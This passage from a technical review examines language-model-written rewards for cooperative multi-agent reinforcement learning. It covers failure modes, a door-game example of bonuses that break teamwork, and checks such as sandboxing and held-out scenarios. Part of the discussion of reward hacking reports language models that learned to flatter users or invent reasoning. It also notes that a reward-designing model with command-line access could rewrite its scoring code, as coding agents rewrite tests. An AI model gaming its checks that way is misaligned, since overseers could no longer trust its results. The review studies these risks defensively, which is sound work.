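In Simple Spread, the team could learn reasonably well without shaping, and changing the weights every episode ruined its performance. With smoothing, which moved the weights only 20 per cent of the way towards each new proposal, shaping did better than no shaping. In foraging, even unstable shaping was far better than none, because the team hardly ever succeeded without it. The traffic signals already receive a frequent reward from the environment, so in this respect they are closer to Simple Spread than to foraging.

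The result may not carry over directly, because MAESTRO waits at least three episodes between revisions and uses a different learner. When the researchers replaced QMIX with VDN, success in Simple Spread fell from 80.0 to 75.2 per cent, a small drop compared with the variation between seeds. The risk from stale rewards is still worth testing, and recalculating the part of each stored reward that the model sets would avoid it. If stale rewards did hold A7 back, the experiment underestimates what its reward could achieve.

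### What a decisive version would include

The study shows that the arrangement is workable. A small model supplied traffic scenarios, reward parameters and priors throughout training, at a cost of less than half a dollar per run, and the finished controller makes no model calls. The results do not establish that the scenarios, reward parameters or priors improved traffic control. Wu labelled the December 2025 version preliminary and said extended experiments would follow. That version was still the latest in January 2026, and no independent replication is known.

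A decisive experiment would separate the three contributions and include controls without the model. Seven configurations would be enough:

1. ordinary Hangzhou traffic and the environment's reward;
2. MAESTRO's difficulty rule with random settings instead of the model's descriptions;
3. the model's curriculum alone, as in A2;
4. the model's curriculum with the model-set reward;
5. the model's curriculum with the prior;
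6. the model's curriculum with a reward template whose weights people set once;
7. the full system.

After training, every team should control the same test episodes with learning switched off. These episodes should include recorded traffic from days not used in training and generated traffic at several fixed difficulties. The fixed-time controller should run on the same episodes, and a stronger learner such as MAPPO should train on the ordinary traffic for comparison. The main results should be delay and throughput, averaged over all seeds, and the share of runs that fall below a preset standard, since that share would directly test the claim about reliability.

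With 26 seeds each, the seven configurations would need 182 training runs. At 3.5 hours per run and a dollar per GPU-hour, they would cost about $640, plus less than $90 for model calls. Training for longer than 72,000 steps would raise the cost in proportion but give the learned controllers a fairer chance of beating the timetable.

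## How model-written rewards mislead a team, and which checks catch it

A generated reward can fail a team in four ways.

- Broken code crashes, or it runs but reads the wrong variable. A program that should reward deliveries might read a counter that also includes invalid ones.
- Hackable shaping pays for something that agents can collect without doing the task, such as picking up the same onion again and again.
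- Divided incentives arise when an agent earns more by competing with its teammates, or by leaving the work to them, than by cooperating.
- An incomplete task reward omits something that people care about, such as collisions or wasted food. People usually write this reward themselves.

Agents are reward hacking when they earn a high reward without achieving what the reward's designer wanted. The term covers several kinds of failure, so it does not identify which part of the reward needs repair.

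### A bonus that breaks teamwork

Suppose two agents must get a load through a heavy door. Each chooses either to carry the load or to hold the door, without knowing the other's choice. If one carries and the other holds, both receive a task reward of 10. Otherwise the load doesn't move and neither receives anything. A language model adds a bonus s for carrying, because carrying looks like the useful work. Each cell of the table gives A's reward, then B's.

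| | B holds | B carries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | 10, 10 + s |
| A carries | 10 + s, 10 | s, s |

If B holds, A should always carry. If B carries, A receives 10 for holding and s for carrying. Once s is above 10, carrying earns each agent more reward whatever its partner does, so both carry and the team earns no task reward.

With s = 12, two carriers receive 24 in total, while two agents who split the work receive 22 + 10 = 32. Splitting the work earns the team more, but the agent at the door gains 2 by letting go. If both agents trained on the sum of their rewards, they would compare 20 + s with 2s and split the work for any s below 20. A bonus between 10 and 20 therefore fails only because each agent is trained on its own reward. Above 20, failure also earns the higher team total, so the bonus is hackable however the agents share it.

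A smaller bonus can also do harm. Many teams, including those in *GARDEN*, use one policy network for all agents. If the two agents here run the same policy and observe the same thing, each carries with probability p. An agent then earns 10(1 − p) + s on average by carrying and 10p by holding, so learning settles at p = (10 + s) / 20, where the two rewards are equal. The agents split the work with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 per cent without a bonus and 32 per cent with s = 6. A shared policy could assign fixed roles if each agent were told its number.

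A penalty can produce free riders. With s = −12, perhaps to represent wear on the robot, an agent gets more reward for holding than for carrying, whatever its partner does. Both agents therefore wait at the door, and neither fetches the load.

Selecting programs by task reward would reject the one with s = 12, because its team scores zero, if another candidate's team scores more. If every candidate gives a bonus above 10, all their teams score zero, so the comparison should include a team trained without the bonus.

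Other tests could miss the problem. Payoff imbalance, a diagnostic that Urgun and Gungor give their model, is 0 when both agents carry and 1 when a single carrier collects the bonus, although only the second team succeeds. A test like CARD's, which checks that successful episodes rank above failed ones, would pass the program if it added up each team's rewards, since the successful team's total of 32 is more than the failed team's 24.

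A selection rule that uses only task scores cannot make up for an incomplete task reward. Suppose the door is a fire door. One team shuts it after every load and delivers 10 loads an hour, while another props it open and delivers 12. If the task reward counts only loads, the rule will pick the second team, whether propping the door open is harmless or deadly. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them will produce this shortcut. Designers have to include the door in the task reward or test separately whether it is kept shut.

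### Measured failures

The lowest reported rate of invalid code is under 1 per cent, in the truck-platoon study after the model had analysed the simulator. The highest is 100 per cent, for LaRe's unchecked functions in Cooperative Navigation. Urgun and Gungor repair or reject faulty programs but do not report how many there were.

Reward code can run without errors and still fail to teach the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm must press a button. All eight reward programs passed the code checks, but the success rates of the trained policies ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

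Programs that read the wrong variable are harder to count because they raise no error. The closest measurement is from *OCTAX*, where a small model usually misread the end-of-game rules of existing games.

Some valid rewards do worse than the ones they replace. The Eureka-inspired reward in *GARDEN* fell slightly below native shaping in one unseen scenario, and the reward functions tested in *YOLO-MARL* did worse than the ordinary task reward. In the LLM-ALSO experiments by Wu and colleagues, QMIX reached a peak return of 0.85 on the 10 × 10 map with the sparse reward alone, 0.83 with a reward chosen by a single language model, and 0.76 with a setting chosen by people. These gaps are within the variation between seeds, but neither kind of shaping raised the peak.

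A rising score can also hide waste. In Urgun and Gungor's Cramped Room experiments, the best second-generation program delivered slightly more soup than the best first-generation one (9.40 per episode against 9.00) but made three times as many invalid deliveries (0.75 against 0.25). In Forced Coordination, the best first-generation program raised the return, but invalid deliveries also rose, from 0.80 to 1.25. The task reward ignores invalid deliveries, so selection did not favor teams that made fewer of them. The numbers are small, but they would matter if ingredients cost money.

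### Reward hacking in teams and elsewhere

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) recounts a classic example of reward hacking from a single-agent boat-racing game. The game rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning, and the agent circled a small area collecting the same items instead of finishing the race. The survey adds that every extra shaping term in the reward gives the policy something new to exploit. A team has more of these terms if each agent receives its own.

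Well-documented cases in cooperative teams are harder to find. In Devlin and Kudenko's small game, a deliberately misleading bonus taught both agents to choose the actions that lost 10 points, but people wrote that bonus, not a language model. Urgun and Gungor warn of "incentive drift", in which generated rewards lead teammates to compete, but they do not measure it. Su and colleagues open their paper with an invented example of robots that score points by picking up and dropping the same screw.

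The closest case with a model-written reward is the first draft for outnumbered marines in *GARDEN*. Its penalty for individual losses may have made holding back worthwhile, as the penalty for carrying does in the door game. However, the paper does not report how much shaping reward the team collected, and the revision changed several other reward terms too.

Hacking could be common despite the shortage of reported cases, because searches discard the programs that fail and papers usually describe the ones that succeed. If researchers published each candidate's shaping return beside its task return, a hacked reward would stand out because the first would be high and the second low.

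Evidence from robot control is stronger, and it concerns incomplete task rewards. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of trained robots. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. The team also wrote two policies by hand to check that the learning algorithm was not the cause. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards on tasks meant to require walking or crawling.

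Another robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A search that selects by such a score would keep this policy. Two raters are very few, but the force was measured, so it does not depend on their opinion.

Most recent research on reward hacking concerns the training of language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that learned to write longer answers, flatter users or invent reasoning because their evaluators rewarded it. These findings do not apply directly to the small policies in a cooperative team, which cannot reason about how they are scored. The findings are more relevant to the language model that designs the reward. The survey lists rewriting tests among the hacks available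 to coding agents, and a reward designer with command-line access could likewise rewrite the software that scores its rewards.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Reward design by trial and error is much older than language models. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published driving systems. In all eight cases where a system's researchers described their process, they had adjusted the reward until the learner produced a satisfactory policy. A reward designed this way can overfit, working well only with the learner and settings its designer used.

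*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a small grid with one agent. The agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained a simple learner with each of 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agent ate. They then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. The rank correlation between the original and new rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared rankings of 107 expert-written rewards across four learning algorithms, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Each score averaged only ten runs, and random variation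 lowers such correlations, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

One reward scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues chose it because the gap was so large. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but roughly half as large as it first appeared.

They also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could. Of these participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward that was wrong for at least one arrangement of food and water, often because they judged how good each situation was and forgot that rewards accumulate. One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

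Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easy arrangements, 15 had overfitted. The researchers counted a participant as having overfitted if a reward they had tried and abandoned did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is fairly lenient, because the participant may never have intended to use that algorithm.

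Automated search can overfit in the same way, and often has more opportunity to do so. Participants tried about four rewards each, whereas Eureka's original configuration tests 80, usually with one learner and fixed settings. Some of the winning reward's lead is luck. If eight rewards were equally good and their scores varied normally, the best would still typically score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 80 about 2.4. Retraining with new seeds corrects for this luck, but it cannot show whether the reward suits other learners.

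*GARDEN* tested its rewards on new scenarios but always with MAPPO. Wu and colleagues used both QMIX and MAPPO but did not report training either one with the rewards found with the other. A direct test would take one reward found with each learner and train both learners on both rewards. With ten seeds, this needs 40 runs, or about seven GPU-hours at ten minutes per run.

Overfitting the reward to the learner does no harm if a company deploys the trained policies and never uses the reward again. It matters when someone upgrades the learner, reuses the reward or compares algorithms, because a reward tuned for MAPPO will make MAPPO look better than it is.

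### Does the model already know the benchmark?

Overcooked, the StarCraft challenge and Level-Based Foraging have been public for years, so a language model's training text may include their rules, their built-in shaping rewards and papers about them. The model could therefore write a good reward for one of these benchmarks from memory. This possibility weakens the evidence that the method would work on a private warehouse simulator, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good Overcooked team.

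Wei and colleagues and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hid the existing reward from the model, but this is only a partial remedy because it does not remove what the model learned earlier. *GARDEN* gives its model the native shaping, so having memorized it would bring no further advantage, but the model might still have memorized better published rewards.

Renaming the parts of a benchmark would test whether the language model is relying on its memory of that benchmark. For example, cooks could become technicians, onions could become samples, and the pot could become a furnace, with every rule unchanged. If the generated rewards then got worse, the model had probably relied on the familiar names. The new names need to make sense, because calling an onion "object A" would also prevent the model from using ordinary knowledge about cooking, so worse rewards could have either cause.

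The opposite test keeps the names and changes a rule. If a dish had to go into the pot before the onions, a model that followed the new rule would reward fetching a dish first, while one that repeated the published shaping rewards would still reward onions. The test can be done by reading the reward code, without any training runs.

Testing in a completely new environment gives the most direct evidence of how well model-written rewards work on new tasks. LaRe passed such a test on a triangle-forming task that its researchers invented. The test should also include a reward written by an expert, because without one, a poor result might only mean that the task is hard.

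Su and colleagues recommend using new variants of benchmarks and suggest asking the model questions to confirm that it does not know them. The model's answers are weaker evidence, because a model that fails to describe a benchmark can still write code influenced by it. None of the team studies described above compares the same method on original and renamed versions of a benchmark.

### What each check can detect

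| Check | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code in a sandbox, isolated from other files | crashes, endless loops, attempts to alter the scores | code that runs but rewards the wrong thing |
| Bounded outputs | absurdly large rewards | small rewards that agents collect repeatedly |
| Selection on task reward | any flaw that lowers the task score below another candidate's | anything the task reward omits |
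| Held-out scenarios | rewards that work only where the search developed them | flaws that the old and new scenarios share |
| No-change control | revisions that do worse than leaving the reward alone | flaws already in the current reward |
| Review by a second model | suspicious code, some bad behaviour | mistakes that both models make |
| Human reading | wrong variables, obvious loops, missing goals | effects that appear only when agents learn together |
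| Behavioural tests | exploits and side effects that somebody thought to test | everything else |
| Monitoring after deployment | failures in real conditions, if someone measures them | harm before the first alarm |

The sandbox and the bounds need almost no computation, so they should be in place before any training. The code that calculates the final score should run outside the sandbox, where the designing model cannot change it. A bound helps against divided incentives only if it is low enough. In the door game it would have to keep s below 10, but a designer who knew that limit could choose a suitable s without the bound.

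Selecting candidates by task reward is the most useful single check, because it detects harm from broken code, hackable shaping and divided incentives even when the cause is unknown. It works less well after short training runs. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes capability thresholds at which agents' behavior changes suddenly and their true reward drops sharply. A reward that looks harmless after 21 training iterations could therefore fail when a larger network trains for longer, so the final team needs its own evaluation.

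The study by Booth and colleagues shows how much held-out scenarios can add. Of the 30 rewards written by experts, 25 were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when the researchers moved them to opposite corners. A test with only the easy arrangement would have approved 11 faulty rewards. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address such failures more generally by treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and having the agent act cautiously in unfamiliar ones.

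A no-change control shows only whether a revision helps over a short period. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their short branches cannot perfectly predict long-term training. A bad existing reward is also a weak baseline, so a control without any shaping should run alongside the no-change control.

There is little evidence that review by a second model catches misleading rewards. LLM-ALSO's separate critic helped in one setting, but it diagnosed the team's problems rather than checking the reward for faults. Models that judge recordings have another difficulty, which is that video can hide whether the task succeeded. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of task completion from video correlated well with the benchmark score for simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26), where success can depend on forces or speeds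 that are hard to see. One model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people noticed the problem only when they looked for themselves.

Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and the models they train can share blind spots. Using a different company's model as the reviewer, and giving it measurements as well as images, might reduce that risk.

Nobody has measured how many faulty rewards people catch by reading the code. The rewards in the eating and drinking task had only four numbers and still contained mistakes, which suggests that even experts need a method for checking them. A reader should add up what an agent would earn by repeating each rewarded action for a whole episode, then check whether any agent would gain by abandoning its role.

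*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more formal aid, a metric that compares a person's preferences between behaviours with the preferences that a reward implies. The metric may be unreliable if the person states their preferences inaccurately. For a team, it should apply to each agent's reward separately. For example, with s = 12, the team's total reward agrees with a person who prefers split work, but the agent at the door earns 10 when the team succeeds and would earn 12 if both agents carried.

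After training, engineers can test for the same conflict by freezing all the agents except one and letting that agent continue learning with the generated reward. If the team's task score falls, the reward is encouraging the agent to stop cooperating. Before training a team, engineers can also write cheating policies by hand, as the researchers did with the hopping humanoid, and measure how much reward those policies earn.

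These tests are also the main protection before deployment against an incomplete task reward, but only if the team measures what the reward omits. For robots that work near people, that means recording forces, near misses and blocked exits, even when none of them affects the score.

The system still needs checking after deployment. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) points out that reward design assumes a stable environment, and a new road or a change in traffic can make that assumption false. The shaping reward no longer runs after deployment, so engineers must decide in advance which measurements should trigger an alarm and which simpler controller should then take over.

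### The argument that reward engineering is ending

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su and colleagues argue that writing numerical rewards by hand is becoming obsolete for teams of agents. People would instead state objectives in ordinary language, and a language model would turn them into rewards.

1. Language preserves intentions that a formula loses. "Collaborate efficiently" implies little duplicated effort, smooth handovers and recovery from mistakes.
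2. A model can observe the trained agents and revise the reward when they exploit it or when conditions change.
3. Objectives in plain language are closer to human values and easier for people to inspect.

The supporting evidence comes mainly from Eureka and CARD, which train single agents, and from DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained on answers that software can check. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is an analogy.

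A more basic objection is that training still requires a numerical reward. An instruction to maximise throughput while minimising collisions does not specify how many extra deliveries would justify one collision. The language model must choose that number, and a person who approves the instruction has not approved the choice. Su and colleagues themselves warn that different models, or the same model with different prompts, may turn the same instruction into substantially different rewards. Plain language makes the objective easier to read, but the agents train on the code, so someone still has to check the code and the resulting behaviour.

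The claim about revision also needs qualification, because most of the late revisions proposed in LLM-ALSO's example run did worse than no change. A revised reward doesn't affect a deployed team until its policies are retrained. Su and colleagues do recognise that frequent changes can destabilise learning.

The proposed safeguards are sensible: a second model or formal verifier to criticise rewards, safe templates, extensive simulation, and human approval where safety is at stake. Templates rule out some dangerous code, and simulation can reveal bad behaviour. But none of these safeguards adds an objective missing from the reward unless a person or a test introduces it.

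The paper also proposes five experiments, which its authors have not run.

| Question | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Can a model match expert rewards? | generated and expert rewards on difficult team tasks, ten seeds each |
| Does one instruction work in many settings? | the same sentence for different team sizes, obstacles and domains |
| Can a model adapt the reward faster than people? | new teammates, a new objective or changed physics during training |
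| Does the design effort grow with the team? | teams of 2 to 50 agents |
| Do people understand language better than code? | 60 participants predict and diagnose behaviour |

The adaptation test would compare the model with human re-tuning, assumed to be either immediate and perfect or delayed by a simulated 24 hours. If the model beat the delayed version, its advantage would partly reflect the assumed delay, so the comparison should measure how long real engineers take. In the test of understanding, participants should also see a language description paired with code that does not match it, because the mistake most likely to go unnoticed is approving a description of one reward while the agents train on another.

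Su and colleagues estimate that each of the first four experiments would take 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours, and they state that poor results would count against their thesis. In the near term, they expect models to write first drafts of rewards that engineers refine. This forecast is more modest than their title, and it fits the existing evidence much better than an end to reward engineering would. Engineers would spend less time inventing bonuses for picking up onions and more time deciding what the task reward should count and testing whether the trained team does what they wanted.
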